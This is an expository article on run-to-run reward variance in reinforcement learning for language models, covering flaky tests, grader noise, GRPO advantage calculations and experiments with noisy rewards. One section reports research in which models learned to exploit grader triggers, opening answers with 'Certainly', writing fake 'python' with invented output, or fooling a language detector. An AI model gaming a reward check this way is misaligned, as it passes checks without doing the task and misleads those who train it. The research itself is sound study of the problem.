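# Run-to-run reward variance in reinforcement learning environments: how to measure and contain it

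## What run-to-run reward variance is and where it comes from

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts at tasks and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score is called the reward. For language models that write code or operate tools, a program usually computes the reward, for example by running tests on the model's code. Run-to-run reward variance is the variation in reward when the same program scores the same work more than once. Unreliable tests, overloaded machines and language models that act as judges all cause it.

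In *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) graded the same patch, a set of edits to a program's source code, three times, and it passed twice and failed once. The patch was the reference solution to a task from Teleport, an open-source tool for controlling access to servers. Each grading used the same configuration, with a fresh container (an isolated copy of the software environment), four processors and 8 gibibytes of memory. In the failing run, Teleport's code crashed on a nil pointer, a reference to an object that does not exist, and none of the required tests passed. The researchers did not isolate the cause. If a model had submitted that patch during training, it would have earned full reward on two gradings and nothing on the third.

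### The training loop

A task is a problem and a starting environment, such as a bug report and a software repository. The policy, which is the model in training, works on the task step by step, and one complete attempt is called a rollout. A grader turns the rollout's output, such as a patch, an answer or the final state of the environment, into a reward. Training then updates the policy's parameters to make high-reward rollouts more likely, and the loop repeats with new tasks.

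*Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) describes a typical instance. The policy receives a GitHub bug report and has at most 50 turns to read files, edit them, and run commands and tests. When it submits a patch, a separate test suite runs, and the reward is 1 if the patch passes and 0 if it fails. The grader returns nothing else for the attempt, so one wrong verdict mislabels up to 50 turns of work.

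The policy in that system attempts each task eight times, because the update method needs a group of attempts to compare. The method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Any update of this kind needs an advantage for each rollout, a number that sets how strongly to reinforce or discourage it. An older method, PPO, trained a second model to estimate how much reward to expect and used that estimate as the point of comparison. GRPO does without the second model and uses the average reward of the group. For a group of rollouts on one task with rewards *r*₁ to *r*_G, the advantage of rollout *i* is

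*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean(*r*₁, …, *r*_G)) / std(*r*₁, …, *r*_G)

where std is the standard deviation. Every token (a word or fragment of a word) in the output receives the same advantage. A positive value means that the rollout scored above its group's average. If all the rewards in a group are equal, the standard deviation is zero, and implementations therefore add a small constant to guard the division, as *OR Else* (2026) does in its version of the formula.

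Suppose the policy solves a task in four of its eight attempts and the grader is accurate. The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each success has an advantage of +1 and each failure has −1. If all eight attempts are correct and graded accurately, every advantage is zero and the task has no effect on the update. But if the grader wrongly fails one of those eight, the mean falls to 0.875 and the standard deviation rises to about 0.33. The misgraded rollout then has an advantage of −2.65, and the other seven, which are also correct, have +0.38 each. The misgraded solution is correct, yet it is discouraged much more strongly than the real failures in the first example because advantages are divided by the standard deviation. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that this division enlarges advantages on questions where nearly all answers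 are correct or nearly all are incorrect.

### Pass probability and the two parts of reward variance

The pass probability *q* of a fixed output is the chance that one grading returns a pass. A perfectly repeatable grader gives every output a *q* of either 0 or 1. The Teleport patch has a *q* between 0 and 1, but three gradings give only a rough estimate of it. The flake rate is the chance that one grading returns the output's less common verdict, so it equals the smaller of *q* and 1 − *q* and never exceeds one half.

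Neither quantity depends on whether the output is correct. A false pass occurs when the grader passes an incorrect output, and a false fail occurs when it fails a correct one. An incorrect output with *q* = 0.9 has a flake rate of only 0.1, but it gets a false pass nine times in ten.

The law of total variance separates the noise of grading from real differences in how outputs score. Take one task, let the policy produce outputs at random, and grade each output once with a reward *R* of 0 or 1. A single grading of an output with pass probability *q* has variance *q*(1 − *q*). Over all the outputs that the policy might produce,

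Var(*R*) = Var(*q*) + E[*q*(1 − *q*)]

where E stands for the average over outputs. Var(*q*) is the variance between outputs: some patches are more likely to pass than others. E[*q*(1 − *q*)] is the variance within repeated gradings of the same output, and this is run-to-run variance in the strict sense.

If a policy is right half the time, and the grader passes correct outputs with probability 0.9 and incorrect ones with probability 0.1, the average *q* is 0.5. (The difference between the two pass rates, here 0.8, is Youden's index, *J*.) Every output's *q* is 0.4 away from the average, so Var(*q*) = 0.4² = 0.16. Grading noise adds *q*(1 − *q*) = 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for correct and incorrect outputs alike, which is 36% of the total variance of 0.25.

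A perfect grader would also produce a total variance of 0.25 for this policy, all of it from differences between outputs. The variance of a pass-or-fail reward depends only on the overall pass rate, which is one half in both cases. A training team that grades each output once therefore cannot tell how much of the variance in its rewards is noise, and has to grade some outputs again to find out.

Regrading the same outputs doesn't reveal errors that the grader makes consistently. Suppose a grader always rejects the same tenth of correct outputs and always accepts the same tenth of incorrect ones. It errs one time in ten, like the noisy grader above, and its total variance is again 0.25. But every output now has a *q* of 0 or 1, so the variance within repeated gradings is zero. The consistent errors are included in the variance between outputs, so a grader can be inaccurate even when most of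 the total variance is between outputs.

### Policy variation, grader noise and systematic error

People who report that "results vary between runs" may mean any of three things. The most familiar is that the policy attempts a task differently each time. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software repair tasks drawn from GitHub. They tested three models with two scaffolds (the software that gives a model its tools and relays the results) and two temperature settings (temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token). They ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on all 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 rollouts. Across combinations, the gap between the best and worst of the ten runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the standard deviation ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points.

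The spread persisted at temperature zero, where a model should in principle always choose its most probable token. Scores for Qwen3-32B, one of the three models, still ranged from 19.8% to 25.2% with one of the scaffolds. On a task from the web framework Django, two of its attempts at temperature zero were identical for 93 tokens and then differed in wording. One attempt searched a single file and inserted a new method in the wrong place, which broke the program. The other searched the whole directory and found the right place, and the grader judged both patches correctly.

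This kind of variation is useful for training. GRPO learns from a task only when the rollouts in a group earn different rewards, and the advantage should reflect real differences between outputs.

Grader noise occurs when the same output gets different verdicts, as the Teleport patch did. It can also pass a patch that usually fails. Ding and colleagues re-executed one such patch, for a Python project, which the benchmark had officially marked as unresolved. It failed eight of nine runs in equivalent configurations and passed once. In training, that pass would have been rewarded.

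Bjarnason and colleagues did not separate grader noise from variation in the policy, so the spread they measured could include both. Other evidence suggests that grader noise is small on this benchmark. Ding and colleagues re-ran 1,929 evaluations on SWE-bench Verified tasks three times each, using fixed patches stored by the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that modifies its own code. Only two evaluations gave mixed verdicts, and both were on the same task out of 200. Inconsistent outcomes are more common in less carefully chosen tasks. Li and colleagues ran reference solutions three times on candidate training tasks from two collections and discarded 6.8% of one and 9.4% of the other for inconsistent outcomes. They also changed the random seed and shuffled the tests between runs, which exposes instability that a constant set-up would miss.

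A systematic grading error is a wrong verdict that recurs every time the same work is graded. Ding and colleagues produced such errors by reconstructing an offline grading environment with only the software packages the reference solution needs. The reference solution passed on all 11 tasks they had selected. Of 15 other patches that the benchmark had accepted, six failed all three runs, and all six passed every run once the researchers supplied the packages they needed. On one task, patches from three different models each used a version of a small library that the reference solution did not use. The researchers chose these tasks because they expected trouble, so six in 15 does not estimate how common the problem is. The cases show that a grader can give the same verdict on every run while rejecting work that the benchmark's own networked grader accepts.

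Whether a grading error counts as random or systematic depends on what stays constant between gradings. In 23 of the 1,929 re-executed evaluations, six new runs all gave the same verdict, but it differed from the archived one. Repeating the grading on one machine would have made the grader look stable in all 23 cases. Nine of them involved tests that fetch a web address, which the original graders could reach and the isolated containers could not. Another seven disagreements disappeared when the researchers repeated the runs on a second host machine.

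### Causes

Most research on unstable tests comes from software engineering, where developers call a test flaky if it can both pass and fail on the same code. *Test Flakiness' Causes, Detection, Impact and Responses* (2022), a literature review, groups the causes into categories that include concurrency, test order, network, randomness, hardware and time. All of these can also affect graders that run tests.

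Clocks are among the simpler causes. A test that reads today's date twice fails if midnight falls between the two readings, and a test that silently converts between time zones can pass or fail depending on how the machine is set up. Li and colleagues found that time-zone conversion was among the main reasons they discarded tasks.

Test order matters when one test leaves behind something that affects another, such as a changed setting or a file. *An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in Python* (2021) attributed 59% of the flakiness it observed to order. Most of the order-dependent tests pass alone and fail only after another test has run. A grader that always runs its tests in the same order will not show this instability, but its verdict may be consistently wrong.

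A run can depend on a random seed that nobody set. Python picks a new seed for hashing strings each time a process starts, so the order of a set of words can change between runs. A test that compares that order with a fixed list passes or fails by chance. Dependence on this kind of ordering was also a prominent problem in the tasks that Li and colleagues removed.

The result of a test that calls a network service can depend on the state of the remote server. The Python study gives the example of geocoder, a library that turns addresses into coordinates by calling online services. Its tests can fail because a server is slow or unavailable, regardless of the quality of the patch.

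Thread scheduling is the operating system's choice of which piece of running code goes next. A test may start a background operation and check the result without waiting for it to finish, so whether the test passes depends on timing. *A Preliminary Study of Fixed Flaky Tests in Rust Projects on GitHub* (2025) examined 53 flaky tests that developers had repaired and traced 18 to this cause and another 13 to other concurrency problems. The sample includes only repaired tests, so it may over-represent causes that developers find easy to diagnose.

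Reward variance can also come from outside the tests, through shortages of memory or processor time. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes how a momentary rise in memory use can push a container over a hard limit, causing the system to kill it even if the task would otherwise have succeeded. In the re-execution by Ding and colleagues, cutting each container from four processors to a quarter of one changed the majority verdict only for the two evaluations that were already unstable.

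The remaining cause, which has no counterpart in ordinary software testing, is random variation in the verdicts of a language-model grader. The model samples its verdict, so grading the same transcript twice can give different results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* lists non-determinism as a weakness of model-based graders and warns that vague criteria produce inconsistent judgments. One of its example criteria is whether a customer-service agent showed empathy for a customer's frustration. On a borderline transcript, a judge could plausibly answer yes on one reading and no on the next. Setting the judge's temperature to zero may not fix this, because the software that runs language models introduces small numerical differences, for instance through the way it batches requests. Bjarnason and colleagues name these differences among the reasons why temperature zero does not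 make a model's output repeatable.

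## What random grading errors do to policy-gradient training

Random grading errors weaken the training signal, but on average they do not reverse it as long as the grader passes correct outputs more often than incorrect ones. Youden's index, the difference between those two pass rates, measures how far the grader meets that condition. In terms of the two error rates it is

*J* = 1 − false-fail rate − false-pass rate

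William Youden proposed the index in 1950 to rate medical tests. A perfect grader has *J* = 1. A grader that passes work at random has *J* = 0, and one that passes incorrect work more often than correct work has a negative *J*.

### Why the average direction survives

The simplest policy-gradient method computes, for each rollout, the change in parameters that would make its output more likely. It multiplies that change by the reward and averages over rollouts. Write *g*(*y*) for the change that favours output *y*, and *c*(*y*) for its correctness, 1 or 0. Suppose the grader draws a fresh verdict at every grading, and its chance of error depends only on whether the output is correct. If *f* is the false-pass rate, the average reward for output *y* is

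E[*R* | *y*] = *f* + *J* · *c*(*y*)

and the average update is

E[*R* · *g*(*y*)] = *J* · E[*c*(*y*) · *g*(*y*)] + *f* · E[*g*(*y*)]

The last term is zero because the policy's probabilities always sum to one. Giving every output the same reward therefore favours none of them. This leaves the update that a perfect grader would produce, multiplied by *J*.

The noise still makes individual updates less reliable. Suppose half of a policy's outputs are correct and the method subtracts the average reward, 0.5, before updating. With a perfect grader, every rollout moves the policy towards correct outputs, whether by reinforcing a success or discouraging a failure. If the grader errs one time in ten, one rollout in ten moves the policy the wrong way, and the average movement falls to 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 of its size with a perfect grader. In a group of eight rollouts, there is a 57% chance of at least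 one grading error.

A training team can average this noise away with more rollouts, but the number needed rises quickly as *J* falls. In the example, the signal is multiplied by *J* while the total variance of the reward stays at 0.25. Restoring the original signal-to-noise ratio therefore takes about 1/*J*² times as many rollouts, or 1.6 times as many at *J* = 0.8 and 11 times as many at *J* = 0.3.

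Both assumptions about the grader are necessary. If the training system stores a verdict and reuses it, any error in it repeats instead of averaging out. If some incorrect outputs pass more often than others, training favours those outputs. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the grader with the same two error rates and uses them to correct the update.

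*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grading errors, points out that the scaling by *J* remains exact when GRPO subtracts the group's average reward. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which adds another factor that depends on the noise.

### How the share of bad outputs changes over time

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this factor does over a whole training run. They treat one task as a choice among a few recurring ways of answering it, some correct and some incorrect. Let *p* be the share of the policy's outputs that are incorrect. The overall pass rate is then

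*s*(*p*) = (1 − false-fail rate) − *J* · *p*

and the standard deviation of the reward is σ(*p*) = √(*s*(1 − *s*)). The average advantage of a correct output is *Jp*/σ(*p*), and that of an incorrect one is −*J*(1 − *p*)/σ(*p*). The gap between them is

*J* / σ(*p*)

This gap drives learning. The update moves the log-odds of a bad output in proportion to the gap and to *p*(1 − *p*), and converting log-odds back into a share multiplies by *p*(1 − *p*) again. With learning rate η, and with *t* counting updates, the share of bad outputs follows

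d*p*/d*t* = −η · (*J* / σ(*p*)) · *p*²(1 − *p*)²

Everything on the right except *J* is positive, so the sign of *J* determines how the share of bad outputs changes. The share falls towards zero if *J* is positive, doesn't change systematically if *J* is zero, and rises until the policy produces only bad outputs if *J* is negative. This applies only if the starting share is strictly between 0 and 1, because a policy that never solves a task has no success to reinforce.

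Rad and colleagues conclude that noise with a positive *J* affects the speed of learning but not its eventual outcome. They estimate that training with a grader at *J* = 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps as training with a perfect one. In their fuller model, which includes several correct approaches, the correct approach that starts out most common eventually crowds out the others, and such noise changes how fast this happens but not which approach prevails.

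A grader that wrongly fails 10% of correct outputs and wrongly passes 5% of incorrect ones has *J* = 0.85. When half the outputs are incorrect, the pass rate is 0.9 − 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.475 and σ is 0.499. The advantage gap is 0.85/0.499 = 1.70, compared with 1/0.5 = 2 for a perfect grader, so learning runs at about 85% of the speed it would with a perfect grader.

The slowdown gets worse as the policy improves. By the same equation, learning with this grader runs at 66% of the clean speed when one output in ten is bad, and at 27% when one in a hundred is bad. With a perfect grader, σ shrinks towards zero as failures become rare, and dividing by it magnifies the advantage of fixing them. False fails keep σ from dropping below 0.3 as the policy improves, because this grader fails one output in ten even when all of them are correct.

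Late in training, the share of incorrect outputs falls as 4/(η²*t*²) with a perfect grader. With false fails at any constant rate, it falls as σ₀/(η*Jt*), where σ₀ is the standard deviation that remains when all outputs are correct. Cutting the share by a factor of 100 then takes about 100 times as many steps, instead of 10 times as many. False passes alone do not have this effect, because they stop occurring when no incorrect outputs remain.

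"Twice as many steps" is therefore an approximation that holds best in the middle of training. It becomes exact if the method subtracts the average reward but doesn't divide by σ, as in some variants of GRPO. The advantage gap is then *J* throughout training. The error falls as 1/*t* with or without noise, and noise multiplies the number of steps needed to reach a given error by 1/*J*.

### The code-generation experiment

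Rad and colleagues tested their analysis by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to write Python programs. They used 10,239 training problems and 594 validation problems, with eight rollouts per problem. Unit tests judged whether each program was correct, and the researchers randomly flipped these verdicts at chosen rates. They ran each setting five times for 1,410 updates, or two passes through the data. Validation used the true verdicts and measured the share of problems solved at the first attempt. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8%.

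| *J* | False passes | False fails | Problems solved after training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The experiment supports the claim about the direction of learning much better than the claim about the final result. The direction changed where the theory predicted. The gains for positive *J* also look like slowed learning over a fixed number of steps, since the run with *J* = 0.7 made 73% of the clean run's gain. But no noisy run caught up with the clean one, and the researchers take no position on where the curves would end.

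The collapse at *J* = −0.1 was also far faster than the equation predicts. A grader that is only this slightly misleading should move the policy at less than a tenth of the clean speed, yet accuracy fell almost to zero. Rad and colleagues suggest that as the model got worse, its answers may have grown longer and run into the length limit, and the training software gave truncated answers a reward of zero. Some of those answers would have been correct, so *J* would have fallen further during the run.

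The two runs at *J* = 0.3 show that the kind of error also matters. Rad and colleagues link the weaker result for false passes to their analysis of late convergence, but in that analysis only false fails slow the final stage, which implies the opposite result. The full equation fits the result better. This model failed about 87% of problems at the start, and at *p* = 0.87 the advantage gap is 1.55 with false fails only and 0.68 with false passes only. A hard task produces many incorrect outputs, so when the false-pass rate is high, false passes outnumber the few real successes. The gap figures are rough because 87% is an average over problems of very different difficulty and the equation assumes very large groups.

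A model can also change when *J* is zero. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, after training on random rewards, compared with 29.1 points after training on true rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards. Researchers still disagree about the cause. Possible explanations include a side effect of the way the update limits large changes and the presence of test problems in Qwen's earlier training data. Whatever the cause, improvement on a benchmark that a model may have seen is weak evidence that the grader used in training is informative.

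### Whether more computation closes the gap

If noise only slows learning, more computation should make up for it. Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, an ICML workshop paper. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. They tried every combination of six false-fail rates and six false-pass rates, both from 0 to 50%, with 8, 16 or 32 rollouts per problem. This made 108 runs per model, each with one random seed and one pass through the data. They added noise only during training and measured accuracy with the exact checker.

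Accuracy rose with more rollouts at every noise level, but the gap between clean and noisy training remained. In an equation fitted to the final accuracies, each doubling of the rollouts added about 3.4 percentage points for the larger model. Error rates of 40% in both directions (*J* = 0.2) lowered accuracy by about 18 points. By that equation, making up the loss would take more than five further doublings, from 8 rollouts to nearly 300.

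Less severe noise is easier to offset with more rollouts. In a separate set of runs with equal error rates, the researchers tested a wider range, from 4 to 64 rollouts. The larger model trained with 30% errors and 64 rollouts beat the same model trained cleanly with 4. This is still inefficient, since the noisy run needed 16 times as many rollouts and clean training would also have improved with the extra computation.

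The study's result contradicts the slogan about rate and fate but not the equation behind it, in which time means training steps. Extra rollouts make each update more accurate and leave fewer groups in which every reward is the same, but they do not undo *J*'s reduction of the average signal. The researchers chose a single pass because training reward levelled off well before the end of it, but they did not test whether a longer run would have narrowed the gap in true accuracy.

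The early levelling off may also be due to the KL penalty, which pulls the policy back towards the original model. Mitsuhashi and colleagues used this penalty, but Rad and colleagues switched it off in their experiment. In Rad and colleagues' theoretical analysis, the penalty keeps the share of bad outputs from falling to zero. The share instead settles where the pull of the reward balances that of the original model. Noise weakens the reward's pull, so a lower *J* means a worse final policy, and more training at the same settings would then not close the gap.

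Model size mattered too. According to the fitted equations, error rates of 30% in both directions lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score by one to two points and the 0.5-billion-parameter model's by about 17. These estimates are uncertain because they come from a simple curve fitted to one seed per setting, but other experiments also found large differences between models. Gupta and Joshi report results by Lv, who flipped the rewards for a chosen share of questions. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with 40% of questions flipped, compared with 75.9% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where *J* was still 0.4. The equation for the share of bad outputs does not predict that collapse.

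#### Errors shared across a group

With the same model and the same *J*, how errors are distributed within a group can change the result of training. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained models on short Python problems, with the share of unit tests passed as the reward. In one setting they reversed the results of an entire group of rollouts with probability 10%, and in another they reversed each rollout's results separately with the same probability. Both *J* and the average effect on the reward are 0.8 in both settings.

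With clean grading, Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B both ended with a validation reward of 0.884. When errors reversed the grades of whole groups, Qwen3 8B ended at 0.883 and GLM4 9B at 0.895. When errors reversed the grades of single rollouts, they ended at 0.863 and 0.835. Reversing a whole group's grades reverses the sign of every advantage, so the average over many groups is the clean advantage times 0.8. If all rollouts in a group are correct, reversing all their grades leaves the rewards equal and the update unaffected. Reversing just one strongly discourages a correct solution, as in the earlier example of one misgraded rollout in eight. The size of the difference is uncertain because the comparison used 90 validation problems and only one or two seeds for the single-rollout errors.

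#### Whether false fails or false passes cost more

Mitsuhashi and colleagues' equations give little support for their conclusion that false fails do more damage than false passes and should be reduced first. For the larger model, the two kinds of error have nearly the same coefficients, and a moderate rate of either kind alone raises the fitted accuracy. For the smaller model, a 50% rate of false passes alone lowers the fitted accuracy by about 14 points, and the same rate of false fails alone lowers it by about 10. The researchers advise caution about the fitted optimum, which combines no false fails with about 30% false passes.

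*The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) found the opposite ordering at lower error rates, with accuracy falling more under false passes than under false fails. The model had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained with GRPO, using three seeds per setting. Its average accuracy across six benchmarks was 48.4% with clean training, 47.8% with 10% false fails, and 46.8% with 10% false passes.

Under Rad and colleagues' equation, the ordering could change from one experiment to another because it depends on how often the policy succeeds. At equal error rates, false passes slow learning more on tasks that the policy usually fails, and false fails slow it more on tasks that it usually solves. The two have the same effect when half the outputs are correct. False passes would therefore matter more to a team working on hard tasks, and false fails to a team improving an already reliable model. None of these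 experiments varied difficulty and error type together, so this remains a prediction.

### When errors follow a pattern

All the results so far concern random errors. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared these with what they call systematic errors, which depend on some property of the output, such as its format or a particular word. In their main experiments, the error occurs every time the property is present.

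The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract chains of decimal numbers, using a variant of GRPO with four rollouts per problem. Before training, the models answered about one problem in five correctly. Because the researchers could compute every right answer, they could introduce one kind of grading error at a time and track true performance. The table shows the share of 500 test problems answered correctly after 500 training steps, averaged over 16 attempts at each problem.

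| Error in the training grader | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Fails 20% of correct answers at random | 85.3% | 89.2% |
| Fails 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Passes 20% of incorrect answers at random | 84.0% | 89.7% |
| Passes 50% of incorrect answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Fails correct answers that display equations in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
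| Passes answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Passes answers containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Passes answers containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors mostly delayed learning, and so did systematic false fails. When the grader rejected answers with a common equation format, the models stopped using it and then learned normally. The researchers describe the final effect of moderate random noise as small, which fits the Qwen results better than the OLMo results. When the grader failed half of OLMo's correct answers, the model was still 13.5 points behind the clean run after 500 steps.

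Systematic false passes did much more damage. When the grader accepted any answer close to the true value, the false-pass rate reached nearly 100% by about step 50. Almost every rollout then earned the full reward, so the models had little left to learn from, and accuracy stalled. When the word "Certainly" triggered a false pass, the models learned to open with it and otherwise reasoned mostly as before. When the trigger was "python", they learned to write something that looked like a program and invent its output, and their arithmetic collapsed.

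#### Why *J* did not predict the outcome

The researchers then tried about 60 three-token phrases as triggers, with a separate OLMo training run for each. For each phrase, they recorded how often it appeared before training and the average true advantage of the outputs containing it. They call this second quantity the conditional advantage, and it measures whether those outputs were better or worse than average.

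Rewarding common phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse. "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of outputs, and rewarding it taught the model to repeat its instructions instead of answering, so the model's true reward fell to 0.02. "To the result" was about as common, at 12.1%, but it occurs in normal explanations of addition, and the true reward settled at 0.68. "Let me verify", a rarer phrase with a negative conditional advantage, disappeared during training and did little harm, and the true reward reached 0.89.

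At the start of training, the grader that rewarded "reason step by" had a *J* of about 0.85, since every correct output passed and roughly 15% of incorrect outputs would have contained the phrase. In the worked case, random errors with the same *J* only slowed learning somewhat. Conversely, in another experiment *J* started close to zero because the grader failed every correct answer written in English, but training succeeded after a slow start. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo added repetitive English words that caused the language detector to misidentify the language.

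The theory assumes that *J* stays the same unless something outside the policy changes it, and that assumption fails here. *J* depends on the outputs the policy currently produces, so a policy that learns to use a trigger changes the grader's error rate. Rad and colleagues allow for error rates that drift over time, but someone who measures *J* before training cannot know which way it will drift.

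The other assumption is that all incorrect outputs have the same chance of passing. Under the rule based on the sign of *J*, a grader that never fails correct work cannot cause collapse, because its *J* is 1 minus its false-pass rate, which cannot be negative. But training changes how often the model uses each way of answering, and only indirectly how often it is correct. Ordinary arithmetic earned a reward only when the result was right, about one time in five at the start, while writing "python" earned a reward every time.

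A lower grading error rate can produce a worse training result. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of the grader that accepted answers near the true value, so that it accepted wrong answers on only one side of that value. The new grader made fewer mistakes at the start, but training ended worse, especially for OLMo. The likely reason is that the one-sided range taught the models to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

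These patterns held across three random seeds and two other training algorithms, and in a shorter run with a 32-billion-parameter model. However, the triggers were artificial and the task was simple, and real graders' errors are not always so easy to exploit. Gupta and Joshi report that incomplete unit tests for short Python problems inflated the training reward without changing accuracy on held-out problems, and that the false passes did not grow over 800 steps. Still, wrong outputs that a policy could exploit exist before training starts. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found that three unrelated model architectures already produced the same characteristic wrong outputs, which the incomplete tests then rewarded.

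Randomness can make a systematic grading error less harmful. When Egashira and colleagues made the "python" trigger work only 80% of the time, training was much slower than with a clean grader but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the models stopped exploiting the trigger and learned almost as well as with a perfect grader. Correct answers are always rewarded, so once the model is good enough at arithmetic, solving the problem earns more reward on average than using a trigger that works half the time.

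## How noisy rewards favour lucky outputs

Random grading errors average out in the plain policy gradient because every rollout enters the update, whatever its reward. But most training pipelines also use the reward to decide which outputs or tasks to train on and how much weight to give them. A lucky grade then changes what the model learns from, and more data does not necessarily cancel the effect.

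### Keeping only the rollouts that pass

In rejection sampling, a team draws many outputs for each task, fine-tunes the model to imitate those that pass and discards the rest. Nothing then offsets a false pass for an incorrect output, whereas in a policy gradient all the similar outputs that failed would offset it.

Suppose a policy solves a task 2% of the time, and the grader has a false-pass rate of 3% and a false-fail rate of 3%. Of 10,000 rollouts, 200 are correct, and 194 of those pass. Of the 9,800 incorrect ones, 294 pass. The team keeps 488 outputs, of which only 40% are correct. The grader is right 97% of the time and has a *J* of 0.94, but incorrect outputs outnumber correct ones by 49 to 1, so more incorrect outputs pass than correct ones. Requiring two independent passes would raise the correct share to about 96%, but only if the errors are random, because an output that exploits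 a systematic error passes both times.

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) gives the general formula for a grader that makes no false fails. If the policy's solve rate is α and the false-pass rate is ε, the share of passing outputs that are incorrect is

(1 − α)ε / (α + (1 − α)ε)

This share rises as the solve rate falls. The number of samples doesn't appear in the formula, but according to the paper, heavy sampling lets in solutions that a smaller sample would have missed. If the policy never solves a task, every output the team keeps from it is wrong, and a grader with a 3% false-pass rate will accept at least one output 22% of the time from eight samples and 86% of the time from 64.

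In *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how much wrong solutions reduce the gain from fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 1,300 of its own solutions to introductory programming problems, alongside a fixed set of reference solutions, and varied the share of the 1,300 that passed all the hidden tests. The model gained 7.4 percentage points on held-out problems when all 1,300 passed, 5.4 when three quarters did, 3.6 when half did and 1.9 when a quarter did. The gain was nearly proportional to the share of correct solutions. If the same held for the grader in the example above, the model would get about 40% of the benefit of clean data. The benefit may be smaller, because the wrong solutions in the experiment were for problems the model could also solve, whereas real false passes would often come from problems it cannot.

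False fails do almost no harm in this setting. In a second experiment, the researchers kept the training set at 944 solutions. Replacing a quarter of them with incorrect ones lowered the held-out score by 1.58 points. Discarding three quarters of the correct solutions available for each problem and filling the set from the rest changed the score by only 0.03 points. A false fail removes one of several interchangeable solutions, so the team has to sample more but trains on equally good data, as long as enough correct solutions remain.

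The grader's precision, the share of accepted outputs that are correct, also limits selection after training. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) notes that if a system keeps sampling until the grader accepts an answer, the chance that that answer is correct converges to the grader's precision.

Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, used the same noisy grader to train a one-billion-parameter model and to select among its answers, on the GSM8K arithmetic problems. When 10% of verdicts were wrong, two GRPO runs kept 91% and 106% of the clean run's improvement, which is no measurable loss given that the clean run had only one seed. Using the grader to pick one of 32 sampled answers kept 57% of the possible improvement. If only one of the 32 answers is correct, a 10% error rate produces about three false passes that compete with it. With 30% errors, selection got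 28.7% of questions right, compared with 45.5% from taking the most common answer, which requires no grader. GRPO still kept 61% and 83% of the clean run's improvement at that error rate, though on a different set of questions.

Averaging over many rollouts, which Hou mentions, explains GRPO's robustness better than normalisation does. Hou also attributes part of the robustness to normalisation, arguing that it exactly cancels the average effect of grading errors, but this overstates its effect. GRPO divides each group's rewards by the standard deviation of the noisy rewards, and grading errors do not shrink that standard deviation in proportion to the signal.

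### A lone pass in a group

GRPO keeps the failures in the update, but the weight of each rollout depends on the other rewards in its group. Take a group of *G* rollouts in which exactly one passes. The mean reward is 1/*G*. The variance is (1/*G*)(1 − 1/*G*) = (*G* − 1)/*G*², so the standard deviation is √(*G* − 1)/*G*. The advantage of the passing rollout is

(1 − 1/*G*) / (√(*G* − 1)/*G*) = (*G* − 1)/√(*G* − 1) = √(*G* − 1)

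and each failure has an advantage of −1/√(*G* − 1). In a group of eight, the pass gets +2.65 and the failures get −0.38 each, the mirror image of the lone false fail described earlier. In a group of 16, the pass gets +3.87. (Some software uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by *G* − 1 in place of *G*. The figure for a group of eight is then 2.47.)

On a task the policy cannot solve, an accurate grader fails all eight rollouts and the task does not affect the update. If the grader has a false-pass rate of 3%, 22% of groups contain at least one false pass, and most of those contain exactly one. In a group with exactly one false pass, the update reinforces the incorrect output 2.65 times as strongly as it would reinforce a real success in an evenly split group.

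If every incorrect output is equally likely to pass, these updates do not favour any particular one on average. But each update still makes its lucky output more likely to appear again, so the policy drifts randomly when it should not change. The noise also makes rare successes harder to learn from. If the policy solves a task once in a thousand attempts, a 3% false-pass rate produces about 31 false passes for each real one, and a lone pass gets the same advantage whether it is real or false.

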